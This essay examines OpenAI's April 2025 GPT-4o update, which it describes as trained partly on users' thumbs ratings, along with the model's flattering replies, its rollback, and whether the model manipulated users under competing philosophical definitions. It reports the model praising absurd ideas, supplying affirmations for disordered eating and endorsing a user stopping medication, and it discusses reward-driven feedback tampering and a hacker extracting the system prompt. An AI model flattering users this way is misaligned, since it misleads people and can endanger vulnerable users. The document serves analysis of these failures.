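# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback: did a model trained on user approval manipulate people?

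## The April 2025 update and its withdrawal

In late April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released a new version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed much of what they told it. OpenAI withdrew the version within days. It had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and says it did not intend the result. Whether the model manipulated people depends on how manipulation is defined. Some philosophers think it requires someone who means to trick or covertly steer another person. Others count influence as manipulative whenever it is exerted without regard to whether it shows people real reasons, whatever anyone intended.

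Researchers call the behaviour sycophancy, meaning a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user when accuracy or good judgment calls for something else. Users that spring mostly called it "glazing". OpenAI had already ruled it out in its Model Spec, the published statement of how its models should behave. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler as saying that the Spec has "an entire section on how the model shouldn't be sycophantic."

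GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024 and was the default model. At the time of the April update, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two statements on the episode. OpenAI kept revising the model under the same name, with five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. OpenAI's *Model release notes* described the previous version, dated 27 March, as more intuitive, creative and collaborative. But on 22 April, two days before the next update, *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) was already reporting complaints that ChatGPT had become too eager to please. The April update therefore made an existing fault worse, and a gushing answer from that spring does not by itself show which version wrote it.

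### How OpenAI trained it

A language model begins as a base model, a network trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. It can finish a sentence, but it has no settled way of answering questions until it goes through post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. Engineers start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on a broad set of good answers, some written by people and some by existing models, until it produces similar ones. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, a scoring system rates each one, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Over many rounds, a model can pick up the habit of praising users because praise tends to score well, even if no engineer specified it.

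Each such score is a reward signal. Some reward signals come from a reward model, a second network that stands in for human judges. The textbook kind, as Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, explains, predicts how likely a response is to fall among those that raters chose and not those they rejected. OpenAI uses several signals at once, and it lists the things it considers in picking them: whether answers are correct and helpful, whether they fit the Model Spec, whether they are safe, whether users like them. The simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum,

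R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the score that one signal gives to an answer, and each w fixes how much that score counts towards the total R. OpenAI gives no formula and no weights, so this is only a picture of the idea. But the company is explicit that the set of signals and their relative weighting shape the behaviour that comes out at the end. A new term in the sum, or a heavier weight on an old one, can put a different answer on top even though every other signal scores it exactly as before.

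OpenAI tests many small adjustments to training separately and then combines them in one model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that engineers made many candidate versions for April, each trained slightly differently. They wanted a model that was better at science and coding and at vaguer things such as intuition. The final version included adjustments meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT carry facts about a user from one conversation into the next. The feedback adjustment included an approval signal, which is a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had reason to want this signal because a thumbs-down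 usually means that something went wrong.

### The checks before launch

A candidate model then went through four kinds of checks. One was offline evaluation, in which staff ran the model on fixed sets of prompts before any user saw it and scored it on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treated the scores as a stand-in for how useful people would find the model.

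Hands-on testing is less formal. Experienced model designers, who know the Model Spec well, spend a good deal of time talking to the new model and then judge it. The company internally calls this a "vibe check". It is meant to catch what the automated tests miss, and it openly relies on the designers' taste.

OpenAI's safety evaluations can block a launch. At the time they dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, though OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It measured deception and hallucination (the confident statement of falsehoods) too, but more to track progress than to stop a release. For its most advanced models and for risky new products, the company adds tests for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and has people inside and outside the firm try to provoke bad behaviour. These evaluations are poorly suited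 to sycophancy, because the person at risk is an ordinary user and the harmful answer may contain nothing that a filter would flag as dangerous.

OpenAI runs A/B tests last, giving a small number of users the new version while others keep the old one. It compares the two groups on thumbs ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use.

The winning candidate was reportedly called HH internally. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI selected the few versions that scored highest for intelligence and safety, then tested them on users. Users preferred HH's responses and, four employees told the reporters, were more likely to return to it daily. HH also did well in offline evaluations, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some hands-on testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

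### Release and complaints

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday the 25th. OpenAI told users little about what had changed. Its release notes listed better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to the model's responses, meant to make it more proactive and better at steering conversations towards productive outcomes. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass-kisser* (2025) reproduces another of his posts, also dated 25 April, in which he conceded that the model "glazes too much" and promised a fix.

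By then complaints were coming in quickly. A thread on OpenAI's own user forum, *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, collected some of the top-ranking Reddit posts from a twelve-hour period, including one titled "Is ChatGPT love bombing me?" Users began to talk of manipulation almost at once. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy and flattery* (2025) quotes a Reddit user who accused OpenAI of "psychologically manipulating" its users, and notes that Clement Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, shared the post, remarking that people talk too little about the manipulation risks of AI.

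Most of the evidence from those days consists of screenshots, and many of the famous ones came from people who were testing the model. The best-known is probably the mildest. Someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute this reply to HH. On its own it is weak evidence against the model, since a polite friend might have said the same. The developer Willison (2025) preferred a cruder example from Reddit, in which a user pitched a business selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and praised the user's careful thinking about production, safety and marketing. According to the title of the user's post, it also recommended putting $30,000 into the business. The pitch was plainly a joke, and the user shared the prompt along with the result.

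Another invented case, which CNN (2025) describes as "clearly made-up", was a variation on the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and spares five. A user claimed to have saved a toaster at the cost of three cows and two cats. ChatGPT answered that the user had "prioritized what mattered most" to them in the moment, and that the choice was not wrong but "revealing". Josh Whiton, who describes himself as an AI philosopher, asked about his IQ in deliberately misspelled and ungrammatical English. ChatGPT estimated it at 130 to 145, above at least 98 per cent of people. This example is stronger evidence of flattery than the business ideas, because ChatGPT gave a specific estimate when the only evidence in the message, its spelling and grammar, suggested a lower one.

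The tests that alarmed people were about health. Bloomberg reported on a user who pretended to have an eating disorder; *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats the exchange. The user wrote of embracing hunger pangs and dizziness and asked for affirmations celebrating this. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." The model did what the user asked, but it was wrong to comply, because the request was a warning sign. A person who really was ill might have typed the same words.

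A second health case circulated as an example prompt written by an X account that is often critical of AI companies. The prompt's fictional speaker had stopped taking medication and left their family because the family "made the radio signals come through the walls". ChatGPT thanked the speaker for the trust and added, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Del Valle's *New ChatGPT 'glazes too much,' says Sam Altman*, in The Verge, reports that an editor there entered the same text and got a more measured answer. This difference does not discredit the screenshot, because chat models' wording is partly random, ChatGPT's stored memories vary between accounts, and OpenAI was changing the model's instructions around the same time. But a screenshot shows one answer, picked because it was striking, and is not evidence of how often such answers came up.

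In a third case, nobody outside the conversation can tell whether the user was sincere. *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken's report for the BBC, describes a Reddit user who said that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to come off their medication. In CNN's version, the user also mentioned a "spiritual awakening journey", and the reply began "I am so proud of you." OpenAI declined to comment on the case.

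Sincere queries from named people are rarer and much less dramatic. Goldman, a reporter at Fortune, had asked ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline. It called her material "amazing", "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer", and praised her "great instincts". She admits that this felt good until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. She doesn't date these conversations but presents them as an example of what other users had noticed that week. The Reddit user who spoke of psychological manipulation also described a sincere case, but second-hand. By this user's account, a friend with relationship troubles had been turning to ChatGPT for advice and now heard only that every negative thought was correct and that the couple should break up.

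The tests show what the model was disposed to write, and their results are consistent with one another and with what OpenAI later admitted. They cannot show that the model changed anyone's mind, because the testers did not believe what they were typing. To support that part of the manipulation charge, the evidence has to come from people like Goldman or the unnamed friend, and few such people are on record from the days of the update itself.

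### Patch and rollback

OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Altman wrote on X that day that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night the company changed the system prompt.

A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the company places before every conversation. The model processes it together with the user's message, and the user normally does not see it. A company can replace a system prompt in minutes, but doing so is a weaker way to change the model's behavior than training, which takes longer and changes the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. Lambert stresses that the April update included both new weights and a new prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back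 ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports a related point from Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, that a sycophantic habit fine-tuned into the weights cannot simply be switched off.

A well-known hacker got ChatGPT to reveal both prompts, and Willison (2025) published a comparison on 29 April. The old prompt contained the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The new prompt replaced it with an instruction to "engage warmly yet honestly" and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison at first presented the old line as the cause of the sycophancy. He later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed it was not the cause, and that other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. The new wording was a stopgap while OpenAI prepared to withdraw the model.

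The rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users got the older model first, and paying customers followed on the 29th. Lambert estimates that the whole episode lasted about three and a half days.

Accounts differ on which model OpenAI restored. The DeepLearning.AI item names a version from November 2024, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries say it was the late March version, known internally as GG. The second account is more likely, because OpenAI says it returned to "the previous GPT‑4o version" and its release notes list updates in both January and March 2025, after the November model. The difference matters because users were already calling the March version a flatterer before the April update, and Altman's phrase about the last couple of updates covered it too.

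### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI published its first statement, a short one, late on 29 April. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and that GPT-4o had therefore drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". People normally call a speaker disingenuous for knowing better than they let on, and OpenAI did not explain in the statement in what sense this was true of the model.

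OpenAI published its long postmortem on 2 May, with a timeline, a description of training and a list of promised reforms. It also contains the fullest official description of the behaviour. OpenAI wrote that the model aimed to please, not only by flattery but also by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The company said that it had not intended any of this, and that the behaviour raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. This account is better evidence than any screenshot, because OpenAI could see usage across the whole service and had no motive to make its product sound worse than it was.

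OpenAI attributes the problem to several training changes that had each looked beneficial individually but together weakened the primary reward signal, the main score used in training, which had held sycophancy in check. It gives the approval signal as an example, saying that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and so "likely" amplified the shift, but it does not blame the thumbs ratings alone. It adds that memory made the effect worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment, in which each change "may have played a part".

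Many retellings left out the combination of changes. The DeepLearning.AI item attributes the trouble to overtraining on thumbs ratings, and The Decoder, writing before the postmortem appeared, attributes it to the weight OpenAI gave immediate thumbs-up signals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a similar explanation from their interviews, in which teams inside OpenAI examined what had gone into HH and found that they had "weighted too heavily" the exchanges that users liked. Their account, which came more than six months after the event, attributes the problem to user approval more directly than OpenAI's own text does.

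## The case that the update manipulated users without intending to

Some philosophers define manipulation by a disregard for reasons. On their view, it does not matter that OpenAI did not intend the flattery, because disregard does not require intent.

### Arguing well for the wrong reason

The philosopher Moti Gorin developed an early version of this idea, defining manipulation as influence that fails to track reasons, meaning that it does not depend on them. A doctor's advice tracks reasons if she recommends a drug because it works and would stop recommending it on learning that it did not. Gorin's 2014 example of manipulation is a politician, whose case Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, retells in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024). The politician wins voters over with rational arguments, but she does not care whether the arguments are true and uses them only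 because she thinks they are the best way to win the election.

Klenk thinks that she manipulates her voters, even though they may end up with true beliefs held for good reasons. This is open to doubt, because a defence lawyer also picks whatever arguments will win, and few people would say that every closing speech manipulates the jury. The example is still useful because she doesn't threaten anyone, appeal to fear or lie about the issue, so if she manipulates anyone, it can only be because of why she chose her arguments.

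Klenk has turned this thought into a definition with two conditions, which he sets out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024). The influence must aim at some effect on another person. This rules out accidents, such as the way a very tall man can intimidate people just by standing near them. And the aim of revealing reasons to the person must not be what explains the choice of means. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, an earlier paper, puts it more formally. A person M sets out to manipulate another person S exactly when two things are true:

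(a) M uses a method m to get some action, thought or feeling b from S, and

(b) it makes no difference to M whether m shows S any reasons S may have for b.

Roughly, the manipulator's attitude is "I want this response from you, so I'll use this method, and I'd use it even if it showed you none of your reasons to respond that way." The manipulator need not be conscious of this.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk tests for this attitude by asking whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if the chosen one had not revealed reasons. An honest persuader would have, but Gorin's politician would have kept the same method as long as it still won votes. Klenk also requires that the method actually reveal reasons, and he counts anyone who fails either test as a manipulator. Read strictly, this makes a manipulator of a teacher who tries hard to explain fractions but only confuses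 the class, which can't be right. The 2024 definition avoids this problem because it concerns only what explains the choice of method. That matters for a chatbot, which gives many wrong answers out of ignorance.

Klenk counts as revealing reasons anything that makes people more likely to act, think or feel as their reasons support, and to do so because they recognise those reasons. A picture or a show of emotion can do this, as an argument can, so a chatbot's warmth does not count against it. If a writer shows ChatGPT a promising first chapter, an enthusiastic reply can help the writer see that the chapter is good, provided that a bad chapter would have got a different reply.

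Klenk also separates the means of influence from its outcome. He rejects the view, which he links to Gorin, that manipulators are people who don't care whether the change they want is reasonable for the other person. His counterexample is a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine. The marketer manipulates nobody, even without caring about the lives of everyone who walks past. By the same reasoning, neither the fact that some of the ideas ChatGPT praised were good nor its lack of concern for its users' welfare would settle whether it manipulated them.

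Klenk credits Claudia Mills, who wrote about manipulation in politics in 1995, as a forerunner alongside Gorin. He cites her in discussing a campaign that uses AI to make advertisements with "foreign"-looking people because such images stir up voters most. Her place in this history is a little unclear, because in *Interpersonal Manipulation* he had earlier grouped her 1995 paper with accounts that define manipulation as trickery.

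He first called manipulation "careless" influence, then "negligent", and finally "indifferent", because readers took "careless" to mean that manipulators are lazy or don't plan, when many plan meticulously. "Indifferent" also suits the April update, since developers can work long and carefully on a model that still tends to praise people whether or not they deserve it.

### Aims that nobody has

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk required the manipulator to use a method intentionally. This wording does not fit a language model, which may have no intentions. In later work he therefore interprets both conditions in terms of function, the effect that explains why a system behaves as it does. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping explains why animals have hearts.

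One of Klenk's examples is the roach motel, a web design that makes a subscription easy to start and exhausting to cancel. The design exists because it locks customers in, so that is its function, and Klenk thinks this can be true even if no individual intended it. He applies the point to Facebook too, although its former president Sean Parker said the company knew it was exploiting a weakness in human psychology. Klenk argues that the connection between what Parker or the company intended and what happened to a particular user is still tenuous.

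Klenk's main example is a recommender system, the kind of program that picks the next video on YouTube. Suppose it picks whatever will hold the viewer's attention. Its suggestions meet the first condition because they have an aim in the functional sense, which is to keep people watching. They meet the second because the system chooses each video for its power to hold attention, regardless of whether the video gives anyone a reason to watch it or to believe its content. A good lecture and an extremist rant that hold the viewer equally long are equally good choices. Klenk concludes that whoever runs such a system uses it manipulatively. More tentatively, he suggests that the system itself functions manipulatively.

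He compares manipulation to bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech by someone indifferent to whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to hide it. The comparison offers a way to understand OpenAI's puzzling description of the April answers as "disingenuous". The model's praise for a bad business plan would be disingenuous in this sense if it did not depend on whether the plan was good. The model need not have recognised that the plan was bad and concealed the fact.

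*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Google's AI company DeepMind, defines manipulation differently but also without requiring intent. It discusses AI systems that act only by producing text. Under this definition, such a system's communication is manipulative if a person registers something from it and responds in a way that benefits the system, and if one of three things causes the response: the communication has bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person has adopted a faulty mental state, or the system makes the person worse off for not doing as it says.

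A response "benefits" the system here if it serves the objective that engineers trained it on, for instance by raising its reward. The clause separates manipulation from error because a false statement that earns reward is part of a pattern that training encourages, not just a mistake.

In their first example, a system charms someone into doing what it wants "by complimenting, praising, or superficially sympathizing". They also warn of feedback tampering, in which a system manipulates a person into giving it better feedback. One possible remedy they suggest is to have someone other than the user judge the conversation. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, however, come from the user who has just read the answer and may have enjoyed its praise.

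Klenk would classify some cases differently from Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind. By the DeepMind definition, Gorin's politician manipulates nobody, because her voters deliberate properly and acquire no faulty beliefs. That definition also requires a person to respond, so it excludes flattery that a user ignores, while Klenk's covers failed attempts. Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition may be too broad, since it includes graphic pictures of the effects of smoking and jokes that depend on a moment's false belief. They accept this because, for safety, they would rather be aware of too much than too little.

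### The soggy cereal cafe

ChatGPT's reply that a soggy cereal cafe "has potential" is a good test of the view, because it looks so little like manipulation.

The model's answer counts as an influence, since advice gives a person a judgement to act on. It probably did not change this person's mind, because the question was a joke. But Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, treats manipulative behaviour and manipulated behaviour as needing separate accounts. He proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains, in the right way, how it came about, and he thinks this can happen to someone using technology that has no intentions. If the two are separate, an answer can be manipulative without changing its reader's mind. The joke prompts of April can therefore be evidence that the model was manipulative, but they don't show that it manipulated the people who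 typed them.

The reply probably served to please the user rather than to make the user believe in the cafe. Nothing in OpenAI's description of the training suggests that the model earned reward when people believed in their business plans. The approval signal rewarded answers that users liked. In Klenk's notation, then, b is being pleased and clicking thumbs-up, and any false confidence in the cafe is a by-product or a step along the way. OpenAI wrote that the model "aimed to please the user", which fits, but people use such phrases loosely, so it proves nothing about function. Repeat use is another possible b, since users who had HH were reportedly more likely to come back daily. But OpenAI used those figures to compare finished versions and has not said that it trained the model on them.

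Taking approval as the effect also changes which reasons are relevant. A good reason to give an answer a thumbs-up is that it was correct or useful, but praise for a hopeless idea can win a thumbs-up without supplying any such reason. Kenton and colleagues' definition also supports taking approval as the effect, because a fooled user's thumbs-up is the kind of response that training rewarded, while spending $30,000 without rating the answer is not.

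If the model tended to encourage people, that was probably because encouragement had scored well in training, which would help explain why ChatGPT gave this reply and not a more sceptical one. But this is only part of the explanation, because OpenAI says it also considers correctness and helpfulness when it picks reward signals, and answers that score well on those will often do so by giving people good reasons.

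Klenk is inconsistent about cases where influence is shaped by both approval and accuracy. In one passage he describes manipulators as "completely indifferent" to how they reach their goal, but in another he asks whether revealing reasons "plays a decisive role" in that choice. By the first standard, even slight pressure towards accuracy would mean the model was not manipulative. By the second, its praise was manipulative wherever approval outweighed accuracy, and OpenAI describes a shift in that sort of balance when it says the primary reward signal was weakened. The second standard is more sensible, because most human manipulators have some scruples about what they will say and the first standard would exclude them.

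### Would a good idea have got the same praise?

If ChatGPT would have said the same about a good cafe, its praise carried no information about this one. A smoke alarm that sounds all day gives nobody a reason to leave the building, even on the day of a fire. The point can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

D = P(praise | good idea) − P(praise | bad idea)

D is large for an honest and competent adviser and close to zero for a flatterer, who praises everything. We can infer almost nothing about D from the cafe reply alone, because it shows how the model treated one bad idea but not how it treated a good one.

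Other reports from that week suggest that D was low. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes "uncritical praise for virtually any user idea". The "shit on a stick" business is surely a worse idea than the cafe, yet it got a warmer reply, which Willison quotes as beginning "Honestly? This is absolutely brilliant." Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* mentions an allegation that ChatGPT supported plans to commit terrorism. If it is accurate, the model approved even plans that no adviser with any regard for reasons would back. But people rarely post screenshots of ChatGPT praising a sensible plan or rejecting a silly one, so these examples are bound to make the model look less discriminating than it was.

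The news site Futurism found more mixed results, apparently after the rollback. It reported that ChatGPT had responded to one Reddit user's very bad business idea with "We can still roll this back." Yet when Futurism's own testers proposed a service for peeling other people's oranges, ChatGPT called it "such a quirky and fun idea!" and stayed enthusiastic when they said they had quit their job to pursue it. These results aren't evidence about HH, but they show why two or three prompts are not enough. A proper test would need many pairs of ideas, pitched in the same tone and differing only in quality, with several runs of each.

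Even a D of zero would leave some doubt, because a model that could not tell good business ideas from bad ones would also praise both. Researchers could check this by presenting the same idea as a stranger's. If the model then judged it more harshly, it could evidently see the faults and had been kinder because the idea was the user's.

In the 2024 paper, Klenk suggests comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if the aim had been to reveal reasons to that particular user. For the cafe, such an answer would have pointed out that people can eat cereal at home for very little money, and that most of them try to eat it before it goes soggy. It might have added that a small trial at a market stall would show whether anyone wanted the product. "Has potential" falls well short of that. Klenk is right to offer the gap only as an indicator of indifference, since a model that was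 trying to help but doing it badly would leave a gap too.

### The reply, the model and the training

So far the question has been whether "ChatGPT" was indifferent to reasons, but that name covers several things, and a single reply is the weakest candidate. Klenk points out that wording alone does not make a text manipulative. "You promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation, and to tell which, one has to know how the words came about. The same prompt might also have produced a less enthusiastic answer a minute later. If the cafe reply was manipulative, it was because of the tendency that produced it.

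The tendency to praise and validate people across many conversations belongs to the trained model, where Klenk's functional reading fits much better, and the model's training explains it. It would still be odd to call the whole of GPT-4o manipulative on this account, because the same network also solved equations, and there training presumably favoured answers for being correct. The indifference view supports the narrower claim that the model's habit of praising and agreeing with its users was manipulative.

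Training is an awkward case because it never addresses a user. It changes the network, and the network then writes to people, so the condition about influencing a person does not apply to training directly. Yet training is where the selection happens. One of Klenk's earlier examples shows how to examine it. In *(Online) Manipulation* Klenk asks whether the designers of the meditation app Headspace would still have chosen its "Mindful Moments" notifications had these revealed no reasons for being mindful. If they would, because the notifications kept people using the app, the notifications are manipulative. (The manuscript has the answers the wrong way round, but his definition leaves no doubt about which he means.)

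The approval signal was indifferent to whether a reply revealed reasons to the user. A thumbs-up from someone who learned something counts the same as one from someone who liked the compliment, so the signal would have favoured encouraging replies even if they revealed no reasons at all, as long as users approved of them. For this part of the training, at least, the design establishes indifference without any need for screenshots. Evidence is still needed to determine how much this one signal contributed to the finished model.

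Gorin's politician both chooses her arguments and delivers them. In the April update, training selected the praise and the model delivered it, so neither fits his description as well as she does. A defender of the indifference view can reply that this division makes no difference to the user, who receives praise selected for its effect either way. Whether the people who built the training signal were indifferent is a separate question about OpenAI's conduct.

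### A possibility that Klenk placed in the future

In a paper on generative AI accepted in January 2024, Klenk described a case like this as a future possibility. He wrote that applications such as ChatGPT could not yet adjust their output to goals other than predicting text, but that companies might one day tune them for effective influence. He imagined a customer-service program that optimises what it says to increase sales, and argued that it could be manipulative without anyone intending it.

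This underestimated what companies were already doing. In the same paper, Klenk describes how Ouyang and colleagues trained a language model on human rankings of its answers in 2022, which already adjusts a model towards what people prefer. He discusses the method as a possible cure for manipulation, in which people would label outputs as more or less manipulative and engineers would use the labels to train the manipulation away. He doubts this would be reliable, because people are not good at noticing manipulation. He also recalls Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which went wrong as it adapted to users' feedback, and infers that manipulation might appear only some time after a system's release.

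The April update partly realised the possibility Klenk described. OpenAI added a reward signal for user approval, so part of the training optimised for an effect on people. By OpenAI's account, nobody at the company asked for the flattery that emerged, and Klenk thinks a definition based on intentions will miss cases like this. But his sales program has one goal, while GPT-4o had several, some of which worked against flattery. Klenk also expected future systems to build a profile of each person and work out what would persuade them. OpenAI has described nothing like that in the April training, although memory did let ChatGPT draw on facts about the user. Feedback tampering, as Kenton and colleagues described it in 2021, is a closer match because the system's reward there also depends on the judgement of the person it is talking to.

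### Too many manipulators

Klenk acknowledges that the view still needs a fuller account of what revealing reasons involves, and a reliable way to tell when indifference explains a given choice of means. He also warns that the view might make generative AI systems manipulative by definition, which would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses of them. This would be a serious problem for applying the view to the April update, because the March version would count as manipulative too, and OpenAI's rollback would have replaced one manipulative model with another.

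The worry comes from Klenk's earlier work, *(Online) Manipulation*, where he doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons at all, since most cannot grasp causation, let alone what makes one thing a reason for another. If machines cannot have that aim, and lacking it is enough to make influence manipulative, then a navigation app manipulates a driver by showing the fastest route.

He answered at the time that manipulation is not always wrong. Much ordinary selling is manipulative by his definition, and so is a good deal of what parents do with small children, but he did not think all of it was objectionable. This answer defends his definition but weakens the accusation against ChatGPT. The people who accused it of manipulation in April 2025 meant that it had done something bad, and under his definition they would also have to argue that the manipulation was wrong.

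The functional reading is a better way to keep the view from condemning every language model, provided that it applies to both conditions. If a program can have an aim simply because it has a function, revealing reasons can be its function too. Engineers keep a navigation app's route-finding method because the routes are right, so the app passes whether or not it understands anything. A chatbot would also pass if its encouragement had survived training only where the encouragement was deserved. On this reading, HH could turn out worse than the previous version, though perhaps only by degree, since users were already calling that version a flatterer.

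Klenk claims in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that one either manipulates or does not, which is hard to reconcile with a difference of degree. Applying the claim here requires a threshold for how large a part accuracy must play in explaining an answer before the answer stops being manipulative. Without that threshold and the weights OpenAI gave its reward signals, Klenk's view supports a firm conclusion about the approval signal but a much less certain one about the model people talked to.

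## The case that it was a training error and not manipulation

OpenAI described the April update as a training mistake. One can accept that account, agree that the flattery was dangerous, and still deny that the model manipulated anyone. If a factory miscalibrates bathroom scales so that they read five kilos too low, their owners get a flattering number every morning, but nobody would say that the scales manipulate them. People who deny that the model manipulated users can appeal to definitions of manipulation that compete with Klenk's. They can also argue that his definition either excludes the update or includes far too much.

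### Nobody meant to mislead

The most influential account of manipulation that requires intention comes from the philosopher Robert Noggle, who in 1996 defined manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised by Noggle in March 2026) calls this kind of view the trickery account. A common example is Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and baseless suspicions.

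The argument that GPT-4o did not manipulate people depends on defining manipulation as an attempt. According to *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, a 2024 critique, Noggle's manipulator intentionally moves someone away from norms that the manipulator accepts. OpenAI's Model Spec included a norm against flattery, and nothing in the public record suggests that the company's staff wanted users to overrate their business plans. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can intend anything, but GPT-4o could hardly have been trying to mislead someone about a soggy cereal cafe unless it had some view of what the cafe was worth.

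In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) defends a wider theory, the Mistake Account, which now treats manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake. He adopts it because nagging and peer pressure seem manipulative although they need not trick anyone. Trickery induces a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure induces akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement.

The encyclopedia's version of this formula does not mention intention, and the April flattery may well satisfy it. Praise for a bad plan pleases the person who made it largely because they mistake the praise for a judgement of the plan. But a one-line summary is weak evidence that Noggle has dropped a condition he held for years, and Klenk reads the 2020 version of the theory as still requiring an intention to induce the mistake. The publisher's description of the book lists flattery as a form of ordinary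 manipulation, but human flatterers usually flatter knowingly.

Other philosophers have tried to define manipulation without requiring intention. On Anne Barnhill's version of the trickery account, an influence is manipulative if it makes people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them, in ways that typically do not serve their interests. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant gifts for relatives who neglect her. Joan manipulates them into feeling guilty, although she has no conscious intention of doing so. The example is persuasive, but it does not show that a chatbot can manipulate people, because Joan still has resentments and wishes that explain her gifts, even if she would not admit to them.

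Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), a blog post by Klenk, describes a case closer to the April update. A web designer wants a page that is "good" in some vague sense and lets software run A/B tests and install the winner. The winning page exploits its visitors. Klenk expects many people to call this manipulative, although nobody intended it. Someone who thinks manipulation requires intent can answer that the page is unfair and that there is no need to call it manipulative as well.

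*The Polite Liar* (2025) similarly extends Frankfurt's idea of bullshit to the output of any process that rewards assertions for seeming convincing, whatever their accuracy, and calls this "bullshit without bullshitter". The concept complicates the case that ChatGPT's April responses were not manipulation, although those who make that case might prefer to call the responses bullshit. If bullshit can exist without anyone who is indifferent to the truth, it is hard to see why manipulation should need a manipulator. Klenk also treats bullshit as one kind of manipulation.

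The encyclopedia also describes a compromise view that manipulation in the full sense requires intent, but that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense or exert "manipulation-like" influence. For anyone who thinks intent is essential, this is the most reasonable description of the April update. It implies that OpenAI's staff did not set out to manipulate people, but that the model's answers resembled manipulation.

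### Flattery that everyone could see

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on people's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is hidden if people are not conscious of it and could not easily become conscious of it by asking what was affecting them, and they feel "played" when they do find out.

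The April flattery was so obvious that users had a nickname for it, which Altman adopted. If manipulation has to be hidden, even a deliberate flatterer has merely attempted it if the other person sees through the flattery. The people who posted ChatGPT's compliments because they found them funny had plainly seen through them.

Klenk replies that manipulation can be open. In a case he borrows from Barnhill, a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". She may see what he is doing, but she still feels guilty and cancels the trip. In Klenk's own example, a marketing expert approaching her thirtieth birthday notices more and more online advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is getting them but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Praise can work this way too, since people may enjoy a compliment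 they know is automatic.

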